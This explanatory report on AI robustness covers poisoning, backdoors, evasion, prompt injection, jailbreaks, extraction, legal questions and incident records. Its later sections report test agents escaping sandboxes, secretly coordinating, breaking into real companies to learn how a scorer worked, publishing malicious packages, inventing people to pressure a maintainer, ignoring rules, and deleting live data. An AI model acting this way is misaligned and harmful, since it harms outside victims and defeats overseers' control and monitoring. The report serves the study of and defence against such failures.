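# Robustness of AI systems against hacking and intentional misuse

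## What counts as hacking or misusing an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes fail by accident, but people can also make them fail on purpose or use them to cause harm. Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended despite errors, unusual conditions or attacks. Robustness against hacking and intentional misuse concerns deliberate acts only. Governments and standards bodies, including those of the European Union, Japan and the United States, now ask AI developers to make their systems robust in this way, in texts ranging from short statements of principle to laws with heavy fines.

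Researchers found in 2006 that an attacker could corrupt the examples from which a program learned to recognise computer worms, and in 2008 that the same could happen to a spam filter. The study of these attacks, which exploit the way AI systems learn from data, became a field called adversarial machine learning. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 200 papers on such attacks from the preceding two years. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 11,000 items published between 2021 and July 2024. The latter is a taxonomy, or classification with agreed definitions, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It excludes accidental flaws and ordinary break-ins to the computers that run AI.

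### Models, systems and the people around them

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs fit many examples. During use, also called deployment or inference, the model receives new inputs and returns answers. Predictive AI sorts or scores things, for instance by labelling an X-ray normal or abnormal. Generative AI produces content such as text and images, and includes the large language models behind chatbots.

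An AI system is the model together with its software, data sources, tools and users. For example, a company chatbot that answers employees' questions from internal documents includes a language model, a login page, a search tool that finds relevant files, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions describing the chatbot's job and what it should refuse. When an employee asks about parental leave, the software fetches the relevant pages and passes them to the model with the question and the system prompt. Those pages may not have been in the model's training data.

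A weakness can therefore lie in the model, in the software around it, or in both. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) classes a weakness as an AI weakness if it exists only because machine learning is present, and as a software weakness if it would exist in any program, as a poor password policy would. Some weaknesses, such as insecure components from outside suppliers, fall under both headings.

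An AI system usually involves several organisations. In EU law, the provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it professionally. Japan's guidelines distinguish developers, providers and business users. For the company chatbot, an AI laboratory might train the model, a software firm might build and sell the finished product, and the employer would deploy it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a flaw in one widely used model can reach every product that other firms build on it. Each product also adds its own risks, such as exposing the files it can search.

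To judge whether a system is safe from attack, engineers write a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' aims into a few categories. Attackers on availability try to stop other people from using a system. Attackers on integrity try to make it produce wrong outputs that suit them. Attackers on privacy seek information that the system should keep secret, including details of the model. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, which means getting around restrictions the owner has set to prevent harmful output. Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker can do little more than send it queries and look at the answers. Testers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

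### Attacks before a system goes into use

Data poisoning means corrupting training or reference data so that a model learns or repeats what the attacker wants. The attacker needs control over some of the data, which is feasible because developers of large models gather text from many public websites, and some later stages of training use contributions from many people. Indiscriminate poisoning worsens the model's performance for all users. Targeted poisoning changes its answers to a few chosen inputs. A backdoor leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a particular trigger, which makes it behave as the attacker chose.

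Attackers can change an AI system's behaviour by corrupting a small part of its training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment on a medical dataset for predicting how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient should take. Researchers introduced malicious samples at a rate of 8 per cent, and the dosage changed by about 75 per cent for half of the patients. Something similar happened outside the laboratory to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft ran on Twitter in 2016. Tay was trained partly on its own past conversations, so users with nothing more than a Twitter account were able to spoil later conversations by feeding it bad material.

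An attacker can also tamper with the model itself, which researchers call model poisoning. This requires control over the model's parameters, which a dishonest supplier has from the start. The attack can reach many victims because everyone who builds on the model inherits the hidden behaviour. In July 2023, researchers at the firm Mithril Security demonstrated this by altering an open language model to give out false information and uploading it to Hugging Face, a large public library of models. Later training does not reliably remove such behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both a customer's fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and extra safety training. An employer could therefore unknowingly install a compromised model in its chatbot.

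### Attacks on a running system

Evasion attacks change a model's input without changing the model itself. The altered input, called an adversarial example, leads the model to a wrong answer, often through changes that a person would not notice. The attacker needs some control over the input, plus either knowledge of the model or the ability to query it, and can then cause a mistake at a chosen moment. Researchers, three of whom also co-wrote *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), made a classifier of the kind used in driverless cars mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Others added noise to an X-ray image, which changed the model's classification from normal to abnormal.

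A denial-of-service attack aims to make an AI system slow or unavailable. The attacker may need only the ability to send queries, because certain inputs make a model use far more computing time and energy than usual, which slows the service for other people. An attacker who controls a document or web page that the system reads can cause a similar slowdown or disable a single function, such as web search.

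Language models introduced a further weakness. A model receives the system prompt, the user's question and any fetched documents through one channel, with nothing that firmly separates instructions from data. It may therefore follow any text that resembles an instruction, wherever the text came from. Prompt injection is text crafted to exploit this and make the model follow an attacker's instructions.

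In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and needs only ordinary access. The attacker may want private material that the software gave the model, control over the tools the model can use, or the system prompt, which firms sometimes treat as a trade secret. Vassilev and colleagues report a study in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 per cent of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

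Indirect prompt injection works through something the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. The attacker needs to control that resource but does not need an account on the system. The victim is often the user, who may get a false summary or lose private data. If the system is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools, it may also do things nobody asked for. In 2023 researchers showed that a web page open in a browser could make Microsoft's Bing Chat seek out the user's personal data, even if the user asked nothing about the page.

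A jailbreak is an input that makes a model disregard its safety rules. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) traces the word to smartphones, where it means removing a manufacturer's restrictions on a device. The attacker needs only ordinary access to get output that the developer tried to block, such as malicious code. Vassilev and colleagues class the jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack whose goal is to enable misuse. Many other writers call it prompt injection, which causes some confusion in the legal debate. If the developer has published the model's weights or lets customers train it further, an attacker can train it to stop refusing, without a jailbreak prompt.

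### Attacks that extract data or models

Model extraction is an attack that copies a model by querying it repeatedly and studying its answers. An attacker with query access can gain a substitute for a model that may have cost a great deal to build. Siva Kumar and colleagues include a case in which researchers recovered a small credit-risk model hosted by the company BigML with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that exact extraction is impossible and that extracting even a functionally equivalent model is computationally infeasible in general. Partial extraction is still possible, and in 2024 researchers derived some undisclosed internal details of commercial language models from queries alone. An attacker can also study a copy to learn much more about how to attack the original.

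Data extraction attacks target the examples a model was trained on. Language models memorise some of their training text, and a user who supplies the beginning of a passage can sometimes get the rest, including email addresses and phone numbers. Larger models tend to be more prone to this. Membership inference is a narrower attack that reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. This can still cause harm if, for example, the data came from patients at a particular clinic. In reconstruction, the attacker rebuilds the data itself. Researchers once rebuilt faces from a facial recognition model using only a person's name and access to the model, and workers who saw the results picked the right person from a line-up with 95 per cent accuracy.

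### Where hacking ends and misuse begins

Hacking, in the everyday sense, means breaking into a computer, but much of what the preceding paragraphs describe involves no break-in. Siva Kumar and colleagues judged whether each of eleven deliberate attacks violated the traditional technical notion of access. Seven, including evasion, data poisoning and model stealing, did not, because the attacker sends material to the system just as a legitimate user would. The four that did included tampering with a model while a customer downloads it.

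Legal scholars have worked through the consequences mostly with one statute, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986, when the internet linked only about 2,000 computers. The act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to "exceed authorized access". The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation objects in *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) that the act explains neither phrase. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), comparing authorisation to a gate that is either up or down for each area of a computer. Entering an off-limits area breaks the law, but misusing data that one has permission to reach does not, according to the trade publication PYMNTS's summary of the ruling.

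Suppose a supplier emails a company a document containing concealed instructions. The company chatbot later reads the document while helping an employee, and sends confidential files to the supplier. In a similar real incident, EchoLeak, a malicious email reportedly caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to leak data from connected company services without anyone noticing, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend. Most people would call this hacking, but the statute fits it badly. Khanna observes in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that the supplier passes through no gate, since the instructions sit in the supplier's own document and the chatbot has permission to open every file it opens. Another part of the act punishes sending a command that damages a computer, but it is uncertain whether an ordinary sentence in a document counts as a command.

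Opinions differ on whether an employee with a valid login commits a crime by jailbreaking the chatbot to write malicious code. The law professor Ido Kilovaty thinks so, because he considers it unauthorised access. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that a developer's content restrictions are a gate in the Supreme Court's sense, and that anyone who knowingly gets past them has gone through a closed gate. The statute also requires that the intruder obtain information, and Kilovaty thinks it makes little difference whether the information was stored in a database or composed by the model on the spot. The closest precedent would be SQL injection, in which a person enters database commands where a website expects ordinary input. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers that unauthorised and illegal. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) proposes ways to limit prosecution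 to a small set of dangerous cases, so that pranksters don't all end up in court.

The objections are substantial. The employee had permission to use the chatbot and did not enter any area closed to other employees, and the malicious code did not exist until the model wrote it. Kerr has also distinguished a real barrier from a mere speed bump, and Kilovaty concedes that it is unclear how good a model's restrictions must be to count as a barrier. Kilovaty calls these restrictions "hard-coded", which probably overstates their firmness. Vassilev and colleagues give system prompts and safety training as the typical restrictions, and both influence what a model tends to write without strictly preventing any output. Henderson and Lemley (2024), *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that the act offers model makers only limited recourse. Before modern chatbots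 existed, Calo and colleagues applied the act to a series of hypothetical cases and found it unclear whether it covered them.

The balance would shift if the employee coaxed the chatbot into disclosing payroll files that the employee has no right to open. Those files look very much like an off-limits area, so the gate test seems to apply almost unchanged. Whether an act is called a "jailbreak" therefore matters less than what the person obtained and whether they were entitled to it.

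A broad definition of hacking could cover both tricking a driverless car and wearing make-up to defeat facial recognition, since the two rely on similar technical principles, as Calo and colleagues note. It could also deter researchers who probe systems to make them safer. A narrow definition leaves dangerous acts uncovered and may tempt companies to think that preventing trickery isn't their responsibility. Calo and colleagues argue that a firm that fails to anticipate tricking is as irresponsible as one with poor security in general.

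Finally, suppose an employee uses the chatbot as its makers designed it, asking for a courteous email that invites a customer to confirm some payment details, and then sends the email to strangers to steal from them. This is misuse but not hacking, because nobody has tricked the chatbot or bypassed a restriction. It also falls outside the taxonomy's misuse enablement, which covers only the circumvention of technical restrictions. Such misuse is very hard to stop at the level of the model because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, a phishing email can look identical to a harmless one. That leaves fraud law and the developer's terms of use. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had suspended some accounts for breaking such terms, but none had sued a violator for damages or an injunction.

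For people who build or regulate AI systems, hacking is best understood as exploiting a weakness in a system to change its behaviour, stop it or extract its secrets without permission. Intentional misuse is using a system, often with permitted access, for a harmful purpose that its developer did not intend. By these definitions, the supplier's doctored document is hacking, the employee's phishing email is misuse, and jailbreaking the chatbot to get malicious code is both, regardless of how an American court would rule.

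### Principles, guidelines, standards and laws

Texts that call for protection against hacking and misuse differ in how binding they are. A principle states an aim, such as that AI should be secure, without saying how to reach it. A guideline recommends practices to particular people, who may decline to follow them. A technical standard sets out requirements or methods in enough detail to check a product against them, and is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it compulsory. A law binds everyone it covers, and breaking it can bring a fine or, as with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a criminal conviction. Principles and guidelines that carry no legal penalty of their own are called soft law. These categories can overlap in practice, as the NIST taxonomy shows. NIST describes it as voluntary guidelines and disclaims any force of law in a footnote. Yet in a slide presentation the taxonomy's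 lead author, Vassilev, calls it a "standard" and expects its new index of attacks to help industry build products that check compliance. If a buyer writes such a check into a contract, the voluntary text becomes binding on the seller.

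## How does an attack differ from an accidental malfunction?

Accidental malfunctions come from conditions a system happens to meet, such as rain, glare or a dirty lens, whereas an attacker searches for conditions that make it fail. If a road-sign classifier reads 99 signs out of 100 correctly in testing, that figure is a fair guide to how often it will fail on ordinary roads, but a poor guide to how well it will withstand an attack. Suppose the classifier misreads a stop sign only when a sticker sits in one particular corner. Most drivers will never pass such a sign, but an attacker who learns of the weakness can cause the error by putting a sticker there.

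### Average loss and worst-case loss

Engineers write this difference down as two formulas. Both use a loss, which is a number for how bad a model's mistake is. In the simplest version the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Let x be an input such as a photo of a road sign, y the correct answer, f(x) the model's answer and L(f(x), y) the loss. The average loss is

E[ L(f(x), y) ]

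where E means the average over the inputs that the system meets in use, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones. With a loss of 0 or 1, this is simply the error rate, or 0.01 for the supplier's classifier.

An attacker can change the input. Let d be one such change, and let Δ (the Greek letter delta) be the set of all the changes that the attacker is able to make, for instance any stickers that cover up to a tenth of the sign. The worst-case loss is

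E[ max L(f(x + d), y) ]

where max means the largest loss that any change d in Δ can cause for that particular input. The calculation goes sign by sign. For each sign, find the change that does the most damage and note the loss, then average those losses over all the signs.

Suppose the supplier tests the model on 1,000 photos and it misreads 10, so the average loss is 0.01. Testers then search for sticker arrangements that cause misreadings, and they find one for each of 600 of the 990 photos the model had read correctly. The worst-case loss on the same photos is now at least 0.61. An attacker can always leave a sign alone, so the worst-case loss is never smaller than the average loss. How much larger it is depends on Δ, so a worst-case figure means little without a threat model.

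The worst-case formula is hard to apply because testers can rarely try every change in Δ. They report the worst one they found, and a more skilled attacker may find a worse one. For a chatbot, even defining Δ is difficult, because a user can type anything and a small edit to a sentence can reverse its meaning. The formula also covers only evasion, where the model stays fixed. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples and therefore f itself, so the maximum must be taken over everything the attacker could do to the training data.

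Accidents can become more frequent too. *Safety and Robustness*, an entry by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues in a handbook on trustworthy AI, describes distributional shift, in which the world comes to differ from the data a model learned from. A classifier trained on summer photos of signs may do badly in its first winter. This raises the average loss, sometimes sharply, but engineers can collect photos of snowy signs and retrain the model. Next year's snow will look much the same, but an attacker who notices the repair can look for a different weakness.

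### Repeated tries and backups

Suppose that each attempt to get past a chatbot's restrictions has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, regardless of the results of earlier attempts. The chance that the restrictions hold ten times in a row is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 0.904, so the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is about 10 per cent. That chance rises to about 63 per cent over 100 attempts and more than 99 per cent over 500.

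The same arithmetic applies to ordinary use. If a hundred employees each ask one question and the chatbot gets 1 per cent of questions wrong, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer. For the employees, that is one bad answer among a hundred, and somebody may well spot it and ignore it. But an attacker who wants the payroll files needs only one success and can discard the 99 failures. A developer who reports that an attack works 1 per cent of the time should therefore also say how many tries an attacker is likely to get.

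Real attempts are seldom independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a failed attempt gains nothing. But an attacker can learn from each refusal and adjust the next attempt, so the chance of success may climb well above 1 per cent. Limiting how many questions an account can ask, or suspending accounts that keep probing, reduces the number of attempts without changing the model.

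Backup safety checks look much weaker against an attacker than against chance. If two checks each miss a dangerous input once in a thousand cases and their failures are independent, both miss the same input once in a million cases (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails given that the first has. Independence keeps that second probability at one in a thousand, but an attack that works on both checks pushes it close to 1, so the second check adds almost no protection.

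Accidents, like attacks, can disable two backups at once, as when fog blinds two cameras. Engineers can often foresee shared causes like fog, but an attacker looks for the ones they missed. Two checks built on the same model or trained on the same data are likely to share weaknesses. A backup of a different kind, such as a person who has to approve a payment, is harder to defeat with the same trick.

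### Where the line blurs

Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues use "safety" for threats without malicious intent and "security" for intentional ones, and they observe that growing research on adversarial attacks and data poisoning has blurred the distinction. Their own definition of robustness covers both errors and manipulation, while EU law uses "robustness" for faults and "cybersecurity" for attacks.

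Bad training data shows why an attack can be hard to tell from an accident. If 200 stop signs in a set of road-sign photos are labelled "speed limit", a tired worker may have mislabelled them, or an attacker may have done it on purpose. The model learns the same error either way, and an engineer who looks through the 200 photos may be unable to tell which it was. Careless errors tend to be scattered, and enough of them will lower the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test. An attacker can put the errors where they do most harm, as in the warfarin experiment, or use them to plant a backdoor that ordinary tests will miss. Checking labels helps with both problems, although an attacker who knows about the check can prepare examples that will pass it.

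The poisoner may not be hostile to the public, either. Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (2024), discuss Nightshade, a tool that artists can use to protect their work by poisoning their own pictures, so that image generators trained on them without permission learn the wrong things. The developer of the image generator still suffers an attack.

Human mistakes make it harder to distinguish attacks from accidents. If an administrator leaves a database open to the internet and a thief copies it, the open database was an accident and the theft was an attack, and a fair account of the incident should include both. People also blame AI for what other people did. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the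 broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

Some safeguards work against both accidents and attacks, and others against only one of them. Wang and colleagues tested this by rebuilding reported incidents offline, in 108 versions, and running five current models on them. Each rebuild normally came with a control, a copy that lacked only the cause given in the original report. In one of the incidents, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes. In the rebuild, the software tests used the live database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its work wiped the records. In the control, the tests used a temporary database. The models destroyed the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

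Filters against prompt injection don't help in a case like this, because there are no attacker's instructions to detect. A company that buys only an injection filter is therefore not protected against an agent deleting the database by itself. Requiring the user to confirm risky actions prevented the five models from causing harm in both kinds of case, as did software that tracks where data comes from and where it may go. Wang and colleagues also recommend keeping the passwords for live systems out of an agent's reach, which limits the damage whether the agent has misunderstood its task or a criminal has taken control of it.

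### The search for real attacks in 2023

Much of what researchers know about attacks on AI comes from attacks they carried out themselves. In November 2023, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases to find out how often such attacks had harmed anyone outside the laboratory. Four of the databases collected AI problems, the largest with about 1,400 entries. The other two collected ordinary cybersecurity problems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept one, and a European research project kept the other.

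An entry had to meet four criteria. It had to describe an incident, meaning a real event that was reliably reported. The event had to involve an intrusion, in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness, so a system breaking down on its own did not qualify. It had to have an impact, meaning harm that had demonstrably occurred. The fourth criterion, which Tuovinen and Halunen called intelligence, required the weakness to be in an AI component. Stealing data from an AI company with a guessed password would meet the first three criteria but not the fourth.

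Six cases met all four. Besides the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, they were these:

- Facebook users made small changes to posts so that COVID-19 disinformation slipped past the company's automated filters.
- Twitter users took over a bot belonging to the website remoteli.io with prompt injection and made it post what they liked.
- A coordinated group uploaded many versions of a suicide video, which got it past TikTok's moderation.
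- Criminals beat the facial recognition on a Chinese local government tax system and collected $77 million through fraudulent invoices.
- Someone replaced a component used by PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, with malicious code.

The PyTorch case is a doubtful fit because the attack was ordinary tampering with software that AI developers happen to use. Another 27 cases met three criteria fully and the fourth only in part. Most of these were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. For 8 more, the databases gave too little detail to decide. The two cybersecurity databases contained no clear or possible cases.

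Tuovinen and Halunen offered four explanations for such small numbers. Attackers may rarely have exploited weaknesses in AI. Victims may have kept attacks quiet to protect their reputations. Reports may have existed outside the six databases, such as in the internal files of security firms. Or the databases may have held relevant entries that the search terms missed. They had no evidence to choose among these explanations and assumed that each played some part. They thought it plausible that the real harm was still small, but warned that it might grow quickly.

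### What the records from 2025 and 2026 add

Record-keeping has improved a great deal since Tuovinen and Halunen found nothing relevant in two security databases. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for ranking software risks, publishes a ranking for language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares it with a collection of 7,714 AI-related entries. Of those that fitted the ranking's categories, 6,297 were security entries from three public vulnerability databases. Most of these are notices about flaws and their patches, however, and a flaw can be listed even if nobody has ever exploited it.

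Two new catalogues focus on AI agents and separate real harm from demonstrations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events made public between 2022 and September 2026, sorted by how each event came to light. The records come from 602 candidate reports, with duplicates merged.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
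| Attack or attempted attack seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The registry's 92 harmful attacks can't be compared directly with the 6 cases from 2023. Kumar and colleagues counted attacks on agents by any route, including malicious add-ons and conventional software flaws, while Tuovinen and Halunen counted only attacks that exploited a weakness in the AI itself. The registry lists even the well-known EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a demonstration, because Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to a customer.

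The table also doesn't measure how dangerous agents are. Nobody knows how many agents were running, so the counts can't be converted into rates, and a campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record, the same as the loss of a single database. The figures also depend heavily on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action, 24 per cent involved real harm. This share rises to 31 per cent without the reports from one prolific research site, and to 40 per cent without the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they declare this conflict of interest.

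Wang and colleagues compiled the other catalogue, which covers 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 89 were demonstrations by researchers, including 76 prompt injections. Of the 72 incidents that caused real harm, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. In one of the 62, a user told a personal assistant program only to suggest deletions, but it lost track of that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59.

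Wang and colleagues' selection rules favour accidents over attacks, so their results don't show that attackers hardly matter. They included an incident only if an action that the agent chose had caused the harm, and they left out cases where the agent's owner was the malicious party. This is probably why their proportions differ so much from those of Kumar and colleagues, who recorded slightly more attacks than failures without an adversary. Accidents are also often easier to notice than attacks. The owner of a deleted database finds out quickly, but the owner of stolen data may not, because the thief usually copies it and leaves the original in place.

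The rebuilt incidents also suggest that agents' ability to resist attacks is not the reason harmful attacks are rare. With no attacker involved, the five models caused harm in 20 to 31 per cent of sessions. Prompt injections caused harm less often, in 0 to 28 per cent of sessions depending on the model. But when the incident involved a malicious tool or software package, harm followed in 49 to 73 per cent of sessions. Harm rates in the controls were at or near zero.

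Intentional misuse needs separate records, which come mostly from AI developers. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run predominantly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. A developer can describe only the misuse it catches on its own service, and it chooses which cases to publish.

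Some of the explanations from 2023 now have evidence behind them. Better catalogues revealed more cases, so gaps in the databases were part of the problem. Some victims also fail to notice attacks, which is close to Tuovinen and Halunen's suggestion that victims may stay silent. The best evidence of missed attacks comes from a series of break-ins in 2026 that had no human intruder.

### Break-ins by AI agents under test

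In July 2026 the staff of Hugging Face, which runs a public library of AI models, discovered an intrusion into their systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes what looks like a serious hack. The intruder had reached some internal datasets, taken credentials and spread through several server clusters over a weekend. The company closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, brought in forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It determined from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion. It assumed that an attacker had started the system, using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one.

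Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped from the isolated computers they ran on and took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

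The agents were trying to pass the test. Each had to retrieve secret data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw, and many had impossible tasks. On the message board they soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything. But their written reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the flag, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined in anyway.

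METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though it says such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the report notes it. The team's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. In its own account, OpenAI points to training that had rewarded some forms of cheating, and to agents that almost never gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

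Wang and colleagues later rebuilt the beginning of the episode with 70 agents running on a different, smaller model. Half the agents could not finish their task because a key had gone to another agent by mistake. When a line in their configuration mentioned a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for help on it, and none did when the line mentioned something else. In a version with an explicit rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 stuck agents posted anyway.

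The incident was both a hack of Hugging Face and a failure of OpenAI's own test, but for defence it is more useful to treat it as a hack. Unlike an ordinary accident, the agents tried one route after another until something gave way, and they shared what they learned. Repeated attempts therefore made a breach more likely, much as they would have with human intruders. The right measure of Hugging Face's risk was the worst-case loss, even though no person wished it harm. OpenAI instead had to examine its training methods and the barriers isolating its test to find what caused the malfunction.

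Within six weeks, Anthropic changed its view of which kind of failure it had suffered. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it disclosed three break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing an exercise in which they had to break into fictional companies. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercise.

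One model, Claude Opus 4.7, found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to a "harness and operational failure" (the harness being the software around the model) than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models' reasoning had described everything as a simulation and Anthropic accepted that reasoning as genuine.

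Anthropic withdrew that judgement on 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown pieces of that evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and had been reckless about possible harm. It had also found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

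Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened without the misconfiguration that left the exercise connected to the internet. It took both an open connection and a model that carried on regardless. Newer models may carry on less often. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two of its successors, though Anthropic questions how well a simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

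The Mythos 5 incident also showed that a safeguard can fail for the same reason as the model it monitors. Anthropic tested a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for reckless behaviour after the event. It would have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. Other safeguards that block dangerous actions as they happen would have caught it.

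Other companies soon reported similar events. Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces this, like the Anthropic incidents, to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in a test in May. The programmer Simon Willison files such stories, including the Google case (Willison, 2026), under "accidental cyberattacks" on his blog. The automatically written entry on Meta in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), attributes an attempted cyberattack to the "use and malfunction" of an AI system.

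Calling something an accident can sound like an excuse. The Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote in a letter that "misconfigurations" with testing partners are unacceptable when the stakes are so high, and called for federal standards on testing and containment.

Agents have also misbehaved when they were given internet access deliberately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents access so that they could download tools for a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the most serious, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI had not told the agents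 to leave outsiders alone, and errors in some tasks made them look unsolvable within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to finish properly.

These events fit awkwardly into the existing categories. The agents were hacking, if hacking means exploiting a weakness in a system without permission. But nobody was intentionally misusing the models, and there was no adversary if an adversary has to be a person or a group. A search using Tuovinen and Halunen's 2023 criteria would miss the Hugging Face break-in, one of the most serious AI security incidents of 2026, because the agents exploited weaknesses in ordinary data-processing software rather than in an AI component.

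The maintainer in the AISI case did not need to settle any of this. A stranger had offered suspicious code, other strangers were vouching for it, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the attempt had harmed anyone, but it noted that in several of its cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

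## Why do guidelines treat resistance to attack as part of safety?

People who write AI guidelines tend to treat resistance to attack as part of safety because they want to prevent harm, whether it comes from an accident or an attack. If an AI system recommends a dangerous dose of warfarin, the patient faces the same danger whether a clerk mislabelled the training data by mistake or a criminal corrupted it. The cause matters to guideline writers mainly because accidents and attacks call for different precautions.

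### From preventing harm to resisting attack

Guidelines reason that people who build or run an AI system should take reasonable care that it doesn't hurt anyone. A system that outsiders can take over or trick may do whatever harm they want, even if it behaves well otherwise, so taking care includes making the system hard to take over. Suppose a clinic's dosing program is right 99 times out of 100, but anyone who can email the clinic can change its answers. The clinic can't call the program safe, because someone who wanted to hurt a patient could do it by changing a dose.

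The builders of an AI system can share the blame for an attack with the attacker. A locksmith who knowingly sells a bank a lock that opens with a hairpin has failed the bank even if no burglar ever comes. The argument for holding builders responsible is strongest when they know about a weakness, somebody plausibly wants to exploit it, the harm would be serious and the repair is affordable. It is weak for a film recommender, where a hijacking would do little harm. The argument supports resistance in proportion to the stakes, but it doesn't require systems to be invulnerable.

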